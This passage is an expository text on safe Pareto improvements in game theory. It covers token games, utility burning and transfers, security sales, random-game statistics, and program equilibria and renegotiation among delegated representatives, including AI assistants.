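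The rules do find every safe improvement, and in polynomial time, if the correspondences are max-closed. They are max-closed if we can choose a ranking of the outcomes within each game such that whenever a correspondence allows x₁ together with y₁ and x₂ together with y₂, it also allows the higher-ranked of x₁ and x₂ together with the higher-ranked of y₁ and y₂. The correspondences in the colour example are not max-closed. However we rank the colours, two of the four games must have the same colour at the top, and max-closure would require the assumptions to allow both games to end in that colour, which they don't.

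The two standard assumptions pass the test. For the parliaments' proposal, we can rank the armed outcomes in any order and rank the matching unarmed outcomes in the same order. Then, for any two matching pairs, the higher-ranked armed outcome matches the higher-ranked unarmed one. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the assumptions about pure equilibria and about H and L also pass.

The fast method doesn't contradict the earlier result that finding SPIs is NP-complete under the standard assumptions, because it only works through a list of games whose correspondences are already known. Players who can give their representatives any objectives they like have far too many possible games to list. They can easily compare a few proposals if they know how the games correspond, but making sure that they haven't missed an SPI is hard.

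## Which games can be safely improved

Finding an SPI is hard when every new outcome has to be a cell of the original table. It is much easier if the players can also use lotteries over those cells. Sauerberg and Oesterheld allow this through token games, in which the players commit to translating otherwise meaningless announcements into play of the original game.

### The Seaway Dispute

In the dispute over the newly opened seaway, each country can claim the full seaway (F), including the part inside the other's territory, or only the part that nobody owned before (P). It can assert its claim with its navy (N) or by announcement (A):

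| Country 1 (rows) / Country 2 (columns) | PA | PN | FA | FN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PA** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 | 10, −10 | 10, −10 |
| **PN** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 | 10, −10 | 10, −10 |
| **FA** | −10, 10 | −10, 10 | 2, 2 | −1, 8 |
| **FN** | −10, 10 | −10, 10 | 8, −1 | −50, −50 |

When both countries claim the same area, a navy beats an announcement, two announcements lead to joint control, and two navies fight. A country that claims the full seaway when the other does not provokes international outrage and gets −10. PA strictly dominates FA and FN, so the game reduces to the four cells at the top left.

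If each country expects to get 5, they cannot agree on a single payoff profile. In the token game, each country secretly writes "PA" or "PN" on a slip of paper. They turn the slips over together and carry out the lottery that they have attached to that pair of tokens:

| Tokens | Default payoffs | Token payoffs | Lottery over the original outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA, PA | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | (PA, PA) 1/5, (FN, FA) 2/5, (FA, FN) 2/5 |
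| PA, PN | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | (FN, FA) 1/3, (FA, FN) 2/3 |
| PN, PA | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | (FN, FA) 2/3, (FA, FN) 1/3 |
| PN, PN | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | (PA, PA) 1/2, (PN, PN) 1/2 |

Each default payoff v has become 0.6v + 2, so 2 becomes 3.2, 0 becomes 2, 5 stays 5 and −10 becomes −4. These new payoffs are the averages of the lotteries. In the third row, for instance, country 1 gets 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × (−1) = 5 and country 2 gets 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 8 = 2. An early preprint by Sauerberg and Oesterheld lists −5.5 in the last row, which does not match this formula. The token game is therefore isomorphic to the reduced game and no payoff has fallen, so the token game is an SPI under the two standard assumptions.

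The extra value comes from (FN, FA) and (FA, FN), whose payoffs total 7 and which the countries would never reach by default. The last row is less attractive, since it commits the countries to fight half the time when both write PN. They can't replace this war with a better outcome, because they choose their tokens according to their true payoffs. If (PN, PN) gave each country 3.5, PN would strictly dominate PA in the token game, so both would write PN. A country that would have received 5 by default would then get 1.5 less.

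An observer who sees the slips, the random draw and the countries' moves can tell whether each country kept its promise, without inspecting the inner workings of its government.

### Why some payoffs cannot move

Let V be the set of payoff profiles in the reduced game, and C(Γ) again the set of profiles that the players can reach with lotteries over the full game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an isomorphism token SPI exists exactly when each player i has a function mᵢv + bᵢ, with mᵢ > 0, such that applying these functions to the profiles in V

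- never lowers a payoff,
- raises at least one payoff, and
- always gives a profile in C(Γ).

Suppose that V contains a profile v* that is Pareto-optimal in C(Γ). Its replacement must also be in C(Γ) and must give each player at least as much, so it must be v* itself. Each player i's function therefore has a fixed point at vᵢ*, meaning that mᵢvᵢ* + bᵢ = vᵢ*.

Suppose V contains another Pareto-optimal profile w*. With two players, v* and w* must differ in both payoffs. If player 1 got the same from both, whichever gave player 2 more would be a strict Pareto improvement on the other. Subtracting one fixed-point equation from the other gives

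mᵢ(vᵢ* − wᵢ*) = vᵢ* − wᵢ*,

so mᵢ = 1 and bᵢ = 0 for both players. Each function leaves every payoff as it was, and there is no isomorphism token SPI.

This rules out the Demand Game. Its reduced game contains (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), which are all Pareto-optimal because the payoffs in every cell of the full table add up to at most 2. A linear function that maps 0 to 0 and 2 to 2 also maps −3 to −3, so the outcome that replaces war must be exactly as bad as war.

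The argument is weaker with three players. Two Pareto-optimal profiles such as (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) fix two different payoffs for each of players 2 and 3 but only one for player 1, whose other payoffs might still rise.

### The test for two players

If V contains a single profile, the players can improve on it unless it is Pareto-optimal in C(Γ). For every other two-player game, Sauerberg and Oesterheld give this characterisation:

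| Profiles in V that are Pareto-optimal in C(Γ) | Does an isomorphism token SPI exist? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| One, and it gives each player their highest or lowest payoff in V | Yes |
| One, and it gives only player i their highest or lowest payoff in V | Only if, wherever i gets a different payoff, some lottery gives i more and the other player exactly the same |
| One, and it gives neither player their highest or lowest payoff in V | No |
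| Two or more | No |

The Seaway Dispute belongs in the first row, because even (5, 0) has a strict Pareto improvement, (5, 2). In such games, both players' payoffs can always move a small step towards each player's highest payoff in the full table, which is 10 here. The countries could move every payoff 2/15 of the way to 10. The winner of a naval claim would then get about 5.67 and the loser 1.33, compared with 5 and 2 under the earlier map.

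The earlier game with actions H and L is an example of the second row, since (H, H) gives both players 8 and every other payoff is lower. The players could move all payoffs halfway towards 8, although committing to (H, H) would be simpler. If the optimal profile gives one player their highest payoff and the other their lowest, the players can move the first player's other payoffs towards that highest payoff and leave the second player's payoffs unchanged.

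For the third row, we can change the Seaway Dispute so that (FN, FA) gives (5, −1) instead of (8, −1). Now (5, 0) is Pareto-optimal and must stay fixed, but the other three default profiles are not Pareto-optimal. Country 2's payoff of 0 lies between its −10 and its 5. A line that keeps 0 fixed would lower the 5 if its slope were below 1 and lower the −10 if its slope were above 1, so none of country 2's payoffs can change. Country 1's payoffs can move up to a quarter of the way towards 5, which turns 0 into 1.25, 2 into 2.75 and −10 into −6.25. The outcome (0, 5) sets this limit, because country 1 cannot get more than 1.25 while country 2 gets 5.

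Making peace more attractive can remove the SPI. Suppose joint control in the original Seaway Dispute is worth 4 to each country instead of 2. Then (4, 4) is the only Pareto-optimal profile in V, and 4 lies between −10 and 5 for both countries, so neither country's payoffs can move. The game is in the fourth row, even though war is as bad as before and (5, 0) still has strict Pareto improvements.

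Linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether a token SPI exists, for any number of players. Without lotteries, each pair of tokens would have to lead to a single cell, and the Seaway Dispute would have no SPI, because (5, 0) is the only cell that gives country 1 at least 5 and country 2 at least 0. The payoffs 5 and 0 would both be fixed points for country 1, and by symmetry for country 2.

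### Giving representatives other objectives

The restriction to straight lines no longer applies if the representatives, who choose among the token actions, don't act on the players' true payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer call SPIs of this kind perfect-coordination SPIs. The players invent token actions, tell their representatives what payoffs to assign to these actions, and separately decide which lottery over the original outcomes each token outcome leads to. The representatives' payoffs can be any numbers, but the players' true payoffs must lie in C(Γ).

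If the Demand Game is restricted to its armed actions, Alice and Bob could choose between the tokens "demand" and "refrain" and treat two demands as worth −3 to each of them. The parliaments would translate two demands into mutual restraint, which is worth 1 to each country, and translate every other pair of tokens literally. Alice and Bob face the same choice as before, and nobody goes to war. The parliaments' original proposal needed the unarmed actions as a harmless substitute for war, but this one works without them.

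The players can replace one outcome and leave the others unchanged, since only the representatives' payoffs have to match the default. A strict SPI therefore exists if and only if some outcome that might occur by default is not Pareto-optimal in C(Γ). If the players know which outcomes might occur, they can run the linear-programming test on each one in polynomial time. If the representatives in the Seaway Dispute treated a clash of tokens as worth −10, the countries could settle a clash by a coin toss between (FN, FA) and (FA, FN). Each country would then get 3.5 on average from a clash, instead of the −4 it gets in the token game with true payoffs.

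This requires the representatives to act on objectives that nobody else shares. They also have to choose in two stages, and the extra coordination must not change what the original outcomes are worth. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that it might change them in Chicken, where a driver who refuses to swerve earns admiration for taking a grave risk. The driver may lose that admiration if a token has already removed the risk.

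Artificial objectives are also unnecessary if the players can prove what they would have done by default. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the example of a player known to copy some public figure's strategy. If every player can prove their default action, they can commit to replace any default outcome with a better one, and again an SPI exists whenever the reduced game contains an outcome that is not Pareto-optimal. The commitment links the old outcome to the new one, so the players don't have to assume that anyone plays isomorphic games the same way. But few governments could prove what they would have done. A country that merely reported its default would have reason to say it would have sent the navy, knowing that the agreement would prevent a war.

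### Destroying utility

Players who act on their true payoffs can improve more games if they have more ways to change those payoffs. In their paper on applicability, Sauerberg and Oesterheld first let players commit to destroying some of their own utility, for instance by burning money. This requires each player to be able to lower their own payoff by a chosen amount, but it doesn't require comparing one player's utility with another's.

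Letting players destroy some of their own payoff can help because it can keep one player's payoff fixed while the other's rises. In the Hawk–Dove–Crazy game, the reduced game has one Pareto-optimal profile, (6, 2), which gives player 1 their highest payoff but player 2 an intermediate one. Player 2's payoffs must therefore stay as they are. One default outcome gives (4, 0), and no lottery gives player 1 more than 4 while player 2 gets exactly 0, so the game fails the condition in the third row of the test. But the full game also has an outcome worth (5, 5). If the players choose that outcome and player 2 destroys 5, the payoffs are (5, 0). When players can destroy payoff, they can replace each of player 1's payoffs v with 0.5v + 3 and leave player 2's unchanged.

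For two players, the ability to burn utility changes only the third row of the test, where the condition about lotteries is no longer necessary. It doesn't help in the Demand Game, because the Pareto-optimal profiles still can't move. In games where an isomorphism token SPI is possible only with utility burning, only one of the two players can gain from it.

### Transferring utility

Payments between the players are much more powerful. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players can transfer any amount of utility to each other at a rate of one to one. This gives the players' payoffs a common unit, whereas in the ordinary theory each player's unit is arbitrary. Payments in money would satisfy this assumption if each player's utility rose in proportion to their wealth, but not if a player cared more about losing a dollar when poor than when rich.

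With payments, the players can reach any payoff profile whose total lies between the lowest and highest totals in the table. In Asymmetric Chicken, the token game on the right is then an SPI on the original game on the left:

| Player 1 / Player 2 | Dare | Swerve | | Token Dare | Token Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 6, 1 | **Token Dare** | −6, −9 | 6, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | **Token Swerve** | 2, 5 | 3.6, 3 |

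Player 1's payoff v becomes 0.8v + 1.2, and player 2's stays the same. The highest total payoff in the original game is 7, at (Dare, Swerve), and no total in the token game exceeds it. If player 1 announces Swerve and player 2 announces Dare, they actually play (Dare, Swerve) for (6, 1), and player 1 then transfers 4 to player 2, which leaves them with (2, 5). If both announce Swerve, they play (Dare, Swerve) with probability 0.6 and (Swerve, Swerve) with probability 0.4. Their average payoffs are (4.8, 1.8), which become (3.6, 3) after player 1 transfers 1.2 to player 2.

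If both players announce Dare, they still crash most of the time. Their payoffs must total −15, so they crash with probability 0.88 and otherwise play (Dare, Swerve). This gives them (−7.2, −7.8) on average, and player 2 then pays player 1 1.2, which brings them to (−6, −9). If they could also burn utility, they could play (Dare, Swerve) for certain and destroy 12 units of player 1's utility and 10 of player 2's. They would avoid the crash but end up with the same utilities.

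No other token game of this type gives either player a higher payoff in any cell. The profile (6, 1) has the highest total, so its payoffs cannot change. Player 2's payoff there, 1, lies between −9 and 5, so all of player 2's payoffs are fixed. At (1, 5), player 1 can then get at most 2, because the total cannot exceed 7. A line that keeps 6 fixed and raises 1 to at most 2 has a slope of at least 0.8, and larger gains would require a smaller slope.

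The general condition for an SPI with payments is met if no outcome of the reduced game reaches the full game's highest total payoff. If some outcomes do, one player must get the same payoff in all of them, this payoff must be that player's highest or lowest in the reduced game, and the player must have some other payoff that can rise. In Asymmetric Chicken, player 1 satisfies this condition although neither player has a dominated action. The Demand Game fails it because its three peaceful armed outcomes all reach the highest total of 2, but each country's payoff across them can be 2, 1 or 0.

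### Selling the risk to an outsider

Symmetric Chicken also fails the condition:

| Player 1 (rows) / Player 2 (columns) | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The players' payoffs total 6 in every outcome except the crash. They would like to replace the crash with something better, but if they keep the benefit, the token game is no longer isomorphic to the original. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the players promise the benefit to somebody else and sell that promise in advance.

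The players create a security that pays its holder 24 if both announce Dare and nothing otherwise. They sell it in advance and split the price x equally. The 24 is the difference between the best total payoff, 6, and the total payoff in a crash, −18. If both announce Dare, they actually swerve, get 3 each, and each pay the holder 12. Before counting their share of the price, each is left with −9, the same as in a crash, so announcing Dare is as risky as daring was by default. With that share, each has x/2 more than by default in every case.

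In the mixed equilibrium of this game, each player dares with probability 1/6. An outsider who expects that equilibrium values the security at 24 × 1/36 = 2/3. If the outsider pays this price, the players' expected total rises from 16/3 to 6, the highest total in the game. The same method works for the Demand Game. The security would pay 8 in place of a war, and a buyer who expected the mixed equilibrium would pay 1/2 for it. Each country's expected payoff would rise from 3/4 to 1, as it would under the parliaments' proposal. However, each country would receive the extra 1/4 in advance, whether or not they clashed.

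Any positive price makes the players better off, whatever the probabilities. The buyer has to estimate the probabilities and may lose money, so the arrangement is not an SPI for the buyer. It is the reverse of insurance, since the players receive a fixed sum and pay out when things go badly. If no buyer wants to estimate the probabilities, two groups with separate disputes can swap their securities.

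Selling the security must not affect how the players choose their tokens. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players make no other commitments before the sale, since the players could raise the price by committing to reckless strategies. They also assume that the buyer has no influence on play, since the buyer profits from a clash. A high price could reveal that the buyer expects a clash, so the players keep the price hidden until they have chosen.

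Utility must now also be transferable to the outsider, again without limit. In Symmetric Chicken, each player receives 1/3 and may later owe 12. A player who could avoid the debt through bankruptcy would risk less by daring, and the token game would no longer match the original. The method almost always works if the players can pay, and if the buyer considers every outcome of the reduced game possible and will pay something for any security with positive expected value. Under these conditions, it fails only when every outcome of the reduced game has the same total payoff and no other outcome in the table has a higher total.

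### How often random games have an improvement

To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld used the 350,000 random games mentioned earlier, with 50,000 of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. They drew every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For each game and method, they recorded whether an SPI existed and how much the best one raised the players' total payoff, on the assumption that all outcomes of the reduced game were equally likely. The last column repeats the search with the elimination of actions that a mixed strategy strictly dominates:

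| Method | Games with an SPI | Average gain in total payoff | Games with an SPI, mixed dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One agreed profile** | 7.5% | 0.044 | 10.0% |
| **One agreed profile, with payments** | 10.1% | 0.050 | 13.8% |
| **New objectives for representatives** | 6.4% | 0.042 | 8.5% |
| **New objectives, with copies of actions** | 7.4% | 0.048 | 9.5% |
| **New objectives, with payments** | 12.1% | 0.053 | 18.1% |
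| **Token game** | 9.0% | 0.046 | 13.5% |
| **Token game, with burning** | 10.6% | 0.049 | 16.4% |
| **Token game, with payments** | 46.3% | 0.151 | 51.6% |

"New objectives" refers to changes like the parliaments' proposal, in which every new outcome is a cell of the original table. "Copies" let representatives treat one action as two with different payoffs. The average gains count games without an SPI as zero.

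Token games without extra powers add little to what players could achieve by agreeing on one payoff profile. Such an agreement is available in 7.5% of games, and tokens raise the share to 9.0%. Allowing payments raises it to 46.3%, because in a game with random payoffs only one cell has the highest total. With payments, an SPI exists exactly when elimination removes that cell or leaves it as the best or worst remaining outcome for one of the players.

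In the latter case, often only that player can gain. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that in 33% of all games, token games with payments could help one player but not both. The gains are also smaller where they exist. Dividing the average gain by the share of games with an SPI gives about 0.33 for token games with payments and 0.58 for a single agreed profile.

The experiment did not include perfect-coordination SPIs or outside buyers, but both should succeed in most of these games. Representatives with artificial objectives need only one possible outcome that is not Pareto-optimal, and a large random table almost always has many. An outside buyer needs only some variation in the totals.

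Mixed dominance raised the share of games with an SPI for every method. The relative increase ranged from 11.3% for token games with payments to 54.1% for token games with burning, according to the appendix (the upper figure is 53.4% in the main text). Eliminating more strategies does not always help, because no improvement is possible if the only remaining outcome is already best for both players.

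The stronger assumption is also riskier. *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (Alon, Rudov and Yariv, 2021) analyses an online experiment with random 3 by 3 games. Participants were about twice as likely to play a dominated action when only a mixed strategy dominated it as when a pure strategy did.

### From random payoffs to real disputes

These percentages depend on the sizes of the games, and most of the methods would have done worse on a sample with more large games. Those methods need elimination to remove some actions, which rarely happens in larger square games. Alon and colleagues found that elimination leaves a single outcome in fewer than 5% of random games with seven or more actions per player, and that in 8 by 8 games it removes almost nothing on average.

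Elimination removes much more when one player has far more actions than the other. If one player has two actions and the other has fifty, only about 4.5 of the fifty survive on average. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested only games in which both players have the same number of actions, so their results may understate what is possible in disputes such as one between a buyer who can accept or refuse and a seller who can name any price.

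Games that people have chosen to study seem less favourable to SPIs than random ones. Alon and colleagues compared random 3 by 3 games with 86 symmetric 3 by 3 games from laboratory experiments, and elimination removed fewer actions in the laboratory games. But researchers have little reason to include an action that nobody should play, while a table of a real dispute could contain many. Such actions often make an SPI possible, as disarmament does in the Demand Game, so anyone looking for an SPI should list options that a normal analysis would leave out.

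There is a reasonable case for random payoffs when nobody knows what interactions to expect, as *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) argues. Independent draws also make every pattern of best replies equally likely, which is why *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) treats them as a benchmark. But real payoffs are rarely independent. *On the expected number of internal equilibria in random evolutionary games* (2017) points out that similar strategies can be expected to give similar results against the same opponent. For example, sending 10,000 soldiers should have nearly the same payoffs as sending 11,000, but under independent draws their payoffs differ as much, on average, as those of any other two actions.

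The two players' payoffs may also be related. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) concentrates on games where one player's gain tends to be the other's loss, on the expectation that these are more realistic than games where interests coincide. At the extreme, where the payoffs in every cell have the same total, none of the methods can help. If the players' interests coincide completely, they can agree on the best cell. Independent payoffs lie between these cases, so the percentages are probably too high for games in which the players' interests are mostly opposed.

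In disputes over a fixed prize, such as the Demand Game and Symmetric Chicken, all the peaceful ways of settling without disarming have the same total payoff, and these ties prevent an SPI with payments. Random payoffs almost never produce such ties, but if the totals differ only slightly, only a small SPI is possible. In Asymmetric Chicken, player 1 gets 6 for daring against a player who swerves, and the SPI raises player 1's payoff from a crash by 3. If that 6 were 5.1, the SPI would raise the crash payoff by only about 0.34, and if it were 5, there would be no SPI.

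## Agreeing on the change

An SPI helps the players only if they adopt it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni warns that people or AI systems may fail to do so because they have already made commitments that rule an SPI out or have weakened the other side's reasons to accept one. Even without such obstacles, each parliament chooses its own instructions, and that choice is itself a normal-form game in which the actions are instructions and the payoffs are the expected payoffs of the play that follows.

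### An instruction that nobody can exploit

Suppose each parliament can give one of three instructions. "Default" tells the commission to play the Demand Game as well as it can. "Unconditional" tells it to stay unarmed and treat a clash of leaders as a war, whatever the other country does. "Conditional" tells it to do this only if the other parliament has given the same instruction, and otherwise to play DM. Both commissions see both instructions before they act. If the parliaments expect the mixed equilibrium whenever the two instructions match, the payoffs are:

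| Aliceland (rows) / Bobbesia (columns) | Default | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Default** | 3/4, 3/4 | 5, −5 | 0, 2 |
| **Unconditional** | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | −5, 5 |
| **Conditional** | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 1, 1 |

If both parliaments choose Unconditional, each gets 1, but either could get 5 by switching to Default and invading its unarmed neighbour. If both choose Conditional, a parliament that switches to Default gets 0 instead of 1, because the other side then plays DM and the best reply to that is to refrain. Conditional is the only instruction in this table that survives repeated elimination of strictly dominated actions.

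The threat to play DM is essential. If the conditional instruction made the commission's own judgement the fallback instead, Aliceland could order Alice to play DM in every case. Bob would see this and refrain, and Aliceland would get 2 instead of 1. When the fallback is DM, the same order leads to war. But with that fallback, two parliaments that both mean to cooperate would also go to war if they worded their instructions differently.

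### Program equilibrium

Researchers study such conditional instructions as program games, in which each player submits a program that receives the other players' programs as input and returns an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate, and neither would gain by submitting a different program.

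Oesterheld and Conitzer add a command, "play Πᵢ(Γ′)", which leaves the choice of action in the game Γ′ to player i's representative. A player can use it without knowing how the representative will decide. The "program" could also be a contract with a human representative that refers to the other side's contract, or a single contract that takes effect only when everyone has signed.

They prove that for every SPI there is a program equilibrium in which the representatives play it, provided that the default gives each player at least their minimax value on average. Player i's minimax value is

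vᵢ = min over σ₋ᵢ of (max over σᵢ of uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)).

Player i's minimax value is the lowest expected payoff that the other players can force on i when i makes the best possible reply. If Bobbesia plays DM in the Demand Game, Aliceland's best reply is RM, which gives Aliceland 0. Bobbesia cannot force Aliceland's payoff any lower, because RM gives Aliceland at least 0 in every column. The minimax value is therefore 0 for each country.

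In the proof, every player submits the same program, which compares the other players' programs with itself. If they all match, it plays the SPI. If player j's program differs, it plays its part of the strategy that holds j to their minimax value vⱼ. Player j therefore gets at most vⱼ by submitting a different program. They expect at least that much from the default, and at least as much from the SPI as from the default.

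The condition on the default can fail in the Demand Game. If the commissions would go to war half the time and both refrain otherwise, each country expects a payoff of −1, which is below 0. But the parliaments' proposal is still an equilibrium, because every outcome it can lead to gives each country at least 0.

Comparing the text of the programs avoids an endless loop. If a program instead had to check whether the other would play the SPI against it, it might have to run the other program, which would have to run the first one, and so on. But a textual comparison fails if two programs do the same thing but differ by even one character. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention several more flexible designs, some of which use results from mathematical logic.

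The theorem shows that an SPI can be stable, but many other arrangements are stable too. Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that every payoff profile is the result of some program equilibrium if the players can reach it with independent strategies and it gives each player at least their minimax value. In the Demand Game, this includes every profile in which both countries get at least 0 and the total is at most 2. One such profile is (2, 0), where Bobbesia gives up the desert. The game of choosing programs therefore has its own equilibrium selection problem. The SPI has the advantage that both parliaments can see it is no worse than the default, but that does not make it better than every other program they might submit.

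### When only one player can commit

If only one player can commit, that player might prefer to dictate terms. Aliceland could order Alice to play DM and leave Bobbesia to give way. Likewise, in the Complicated Temptation Game, Player 1 could commit Robot 1 to R2 for a payoff of 5 instead of using the unilateral SPI.

Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that this is often the better choice, but describe two circumstances in which it may not be. Many people who cannot make elaborate commitments are still credibly committed to resisting anything that plainly leaves them worse off, because they have a sense of fairness and a desire for revenge. A player may also want a reputation for resisting coercion, whereas a reputation for going along with SPIs would usually be an advantage.

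How much this matters depends on how likely the other side is to resist. Suppose Player 1 expects the robots to coordinate under the SPI, with either project equally likely. Player 1's expected payoff from the SPI is then (3 + 5)/2 = 4. Dictating gives Player 1 a payoff of 5 if Player 2 complies and 0 if Player 2 restricts access to the resource out of spite, so the SPI is better if the chance of spite is above 1/5. Player 2 would give up a payoff of 3 by acting out of spite, so Player 1 might well doubt that the chance is that high in a single encounter between strangers.

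### Programs that renegotiate

Oesterheld and Conitzer's parliaments have no probabilities to use. DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether players who have probabilities and maximise their expected payoff would also choose SPIs. In their Scheduling Game, two people each have an AI assistant that negotiates the time of a meeting. Each assistant chooses one of three slots. If they choose different slots, the meeting doesn't take place and both players get 0. If they choose the same slot, slot 1 is worth 3 to Player 1 and 1 to Player 2, slot 2 is worth 1 to Player 1 and 3 to Player 2, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each.

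Each player submits the program with the highest expected payoff given their beliefs about the other's program. DiGiovanni and colleagues call the result a subjective equilibrium, which does not require the beliefs to be correct. Suppose each player thinks that the other's program probably asks for its owner's favourite slot but gives way to any program that never yields. Each player's best response is then a program that never yields, but if both submit one, they ask for different slots and do not meet.

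A renegotiation program can prevent this. It contains a default program and a renegotiation function, which assigns to each outcome a Pareto improvement on it (possibly the same outcome). The program works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it acts as its default program would.
2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
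3. If both renegotiation functions assign the same improvement to that outcome, it plays its part of the improvement. Otherwise it plays its part of the default outcome.

In the Scheduling Game, both functions could replace every mismatch with a meeting in slot 3, which gives each player 1 instead of 0.

This leads to a different definition of an SPI. DiGiovanni and colleagues define it as a transformation f that changes each player's program pᵢ into fᵢ(pᵢ). It is an SPI if

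U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every profile of programs p,

with a gain for some player in at least one case. Here U(p) is the payoff profile when the players use the programs p. The earlier definition compares two games that the same representatives might play, and relies on assumptions about how they would play each. In the newer definition, the programs calculate the default outcome themselves before improving on it, so nobody has to assume that people play isomorphic games alike. The cost is that each program must be able to determine what the other's default would have done.

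According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the original definition is nearly a special case of the newer one. In that case, the transformation changes the game the representatives play but keeps their way of playing fixed. The comparison also makes it easier to see what Oesterheld has described as a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. The parliaments' proposal is at least as good as telling the commissions to play the Demand Game, however they would play it, but it may be worse for Aliceland than a quite different instruction, such as always to demand the desert. DiGiovanni and colleagues aim for an SPI that improves on every possible program, which would help to close this gap.

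### Would players choose to renegotiate?

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that adding renegotiation to a default program never lowers a player's expected payoff if the player is certain that nobody will punish it. Not punishing means that, when renegotiation fails, the other side responds to a renegotiation program exactly as it would to the default program inside it. Against any particular opponent, the result is therefore the same as before if renegotiation fails and at least as good if it succeeds. Players who have this certainty and break ties in favour of renegotiating always choose to renegotiate.

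This argument takes the default programs as given, but players who expect to renegotiate may choose more aggressive defaults. Suppose Player 1 thinks that Player 2 will ask for slot 2 with probability q and otherwise accept slot 1. Without renegotiation, insisting on slot 1 is worth 3(1 − q) and accepting slot 2 is worth q, so Player 1 should insist only if q is below 3/4. If every mismatch instead leads to slot 3, insisting is worth 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q and accepting is worth 1, so insisting is at least as good for every q. If both players insist as a result, each gets 1, and a player who would have got 3 without renegotiation has lost 2. Economists call this problem moral hazard, and the artificial −3 solves it in the Demand Game.

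### A guaranteed minimum

Renegotiation also fails if the players want different improvements. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept. This set may depend on how the other program chooses its own. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome that is Pareto-optimal within the overlap. Otherwise, the players keep the default outcome.

They show that under certain assumptions, each player gets at least their lowest payoff from any Pareto-optimal outcome. The profile of these lowest payoffs is called the Pareto meet minimum. In the Scheduling Game, if the players can use lotteries, the Pareto-optimal payoff profiles lie on the line from (3, 1) to (1, 3), so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1).

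To see why players would accept this much, suppose that Player 1 is willing to accept only (3, 1) and that the programs would otherwise end with (0, 0). Adding (1, 1) to the set doesn't hurt Player 1 if it applies only when the alternative is worse. Adding it unconditionally could hurt Player 1, because the rule might pick (1, 1) where it would have picked (3, 1). Adding (2, 2) could also hurt Player 1, because it would give Player 2 a reason to stop accepting (3, 1). Adding (1, 1) gives Player 2 no such reason, because Player 2 gets 1 either way.

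The result requires each player to be certain that the other player will not respond to the larger set by withdrawing outcomes from their own set. The rule for picking an outcome must also never leave a player worse off when the players add outcomes that are better for everyone. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the guarantee cannot be higher in general, because some beliefs that satisfy their assumptions lead players to stop at the minimum.

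The size of the guarantee depends on which actions are in the table. With only the armed actions of the Demand Game, the minimum is (0, 0), so each country does at least as well as if it had given up the desert. With all four actions, a country can invade an unarmed neighbour, which gives (5, −5). This outcome is Pareto-optimal because no other outcome gives the invader as much. The minimum is then −5 for each country, which is worse than war, so the guarantee is worthless.

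The algorithm also has a flaw, which the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges. It offers the fallback outcome to any program that uses this kind of renegotiation, however aggressively, so the other side has little to lose by asking for more. The Center expects that offering the fallback only to programs that have not become more aggressive would solve this, but has not yet confirmed it formally.

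### Choosing among several improvements

The Demand Game has only one SPI of the original kind, but Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a variant that has two. Both countries get an extra action, DL′, which is like DL except that if both play it, Aliceland peacefully annexes the desert. The parliaments can now safely replace war with either (DL, DL), which gives (1, 1), or (DL′, DL′), which gives (2, 0). Compared with war, the first change gains each country 4, while the second gains Aliceland 5 and Bobbesia 3. The problem of choosing between such changes is called the SPI selection problem.

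Suppose there is also a mirror-image action that favours Bobbesia. Each parliament can insist on the version that favours its own country or be willing to accept the other's. If both are willing to accept, they use DL, and if both insist, they change nothing. Let w be the probability of war by default. The expected gains are:

| Aliceland (rows) / Bobbesia (columns) | Insist | Accept |
|---|---|---|
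| **Insist** | 0, 0 | 5w, 3w |
| **Accept** | 3w, 5w | 4w, 4w |

This game is the armed corner of the Demand Game with 3 added to every payoff and the result multiplied by w. The two games are isomorphic, so the players face the same conflict in agreeing on the change as they did in the original game.

It may return in a milder form. If the parliaments play the mixed equilibrium, both insist with probability 1/16. If the commissions would then also play the mixed equilibrium, independently of the parliaments, the probability of war falls from 1/16 to 1/256. But if the same stubbornness drives both decisions, the parliaments will fail to agree in exactly the cases where their commissions would go to war, and the SPI will not make war any less likely.

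Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can avoid the problem by accepting whatever SPI the other side asks for, as long as it can't be safely improved further. In the table, a country that accepts always gains at least 3w. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that an instruction to accept must also specify what happens if everyone gives it, but they consider this a lesser problem. In symmetric games, a symmetric SPI may also be a natural choice.

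Accepting everything can be less attractive if the players can use lotteries and give their representatives artificial objectives. Aliceland could ask to replace war with a lottery that gives (2, 0) with probability 0.4 and (5, −5) with probability 0.6. The average payoffs, (3.8, −3), are Pareto-optimal, so Bobbesia would have to accept the lottery despite doing no better than in war. A cautious country could accept only SPIs that give it a minimum share of the gain, but it would then have to decide how large a share to demand.

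### How often players would disagree

Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often the selection problem arises in their 350,000 random games. They again valued each SPI by its average gain, but this time for each player separately. They counted a game as a bargaining problem if both players could gain but had different favourite SPIs.

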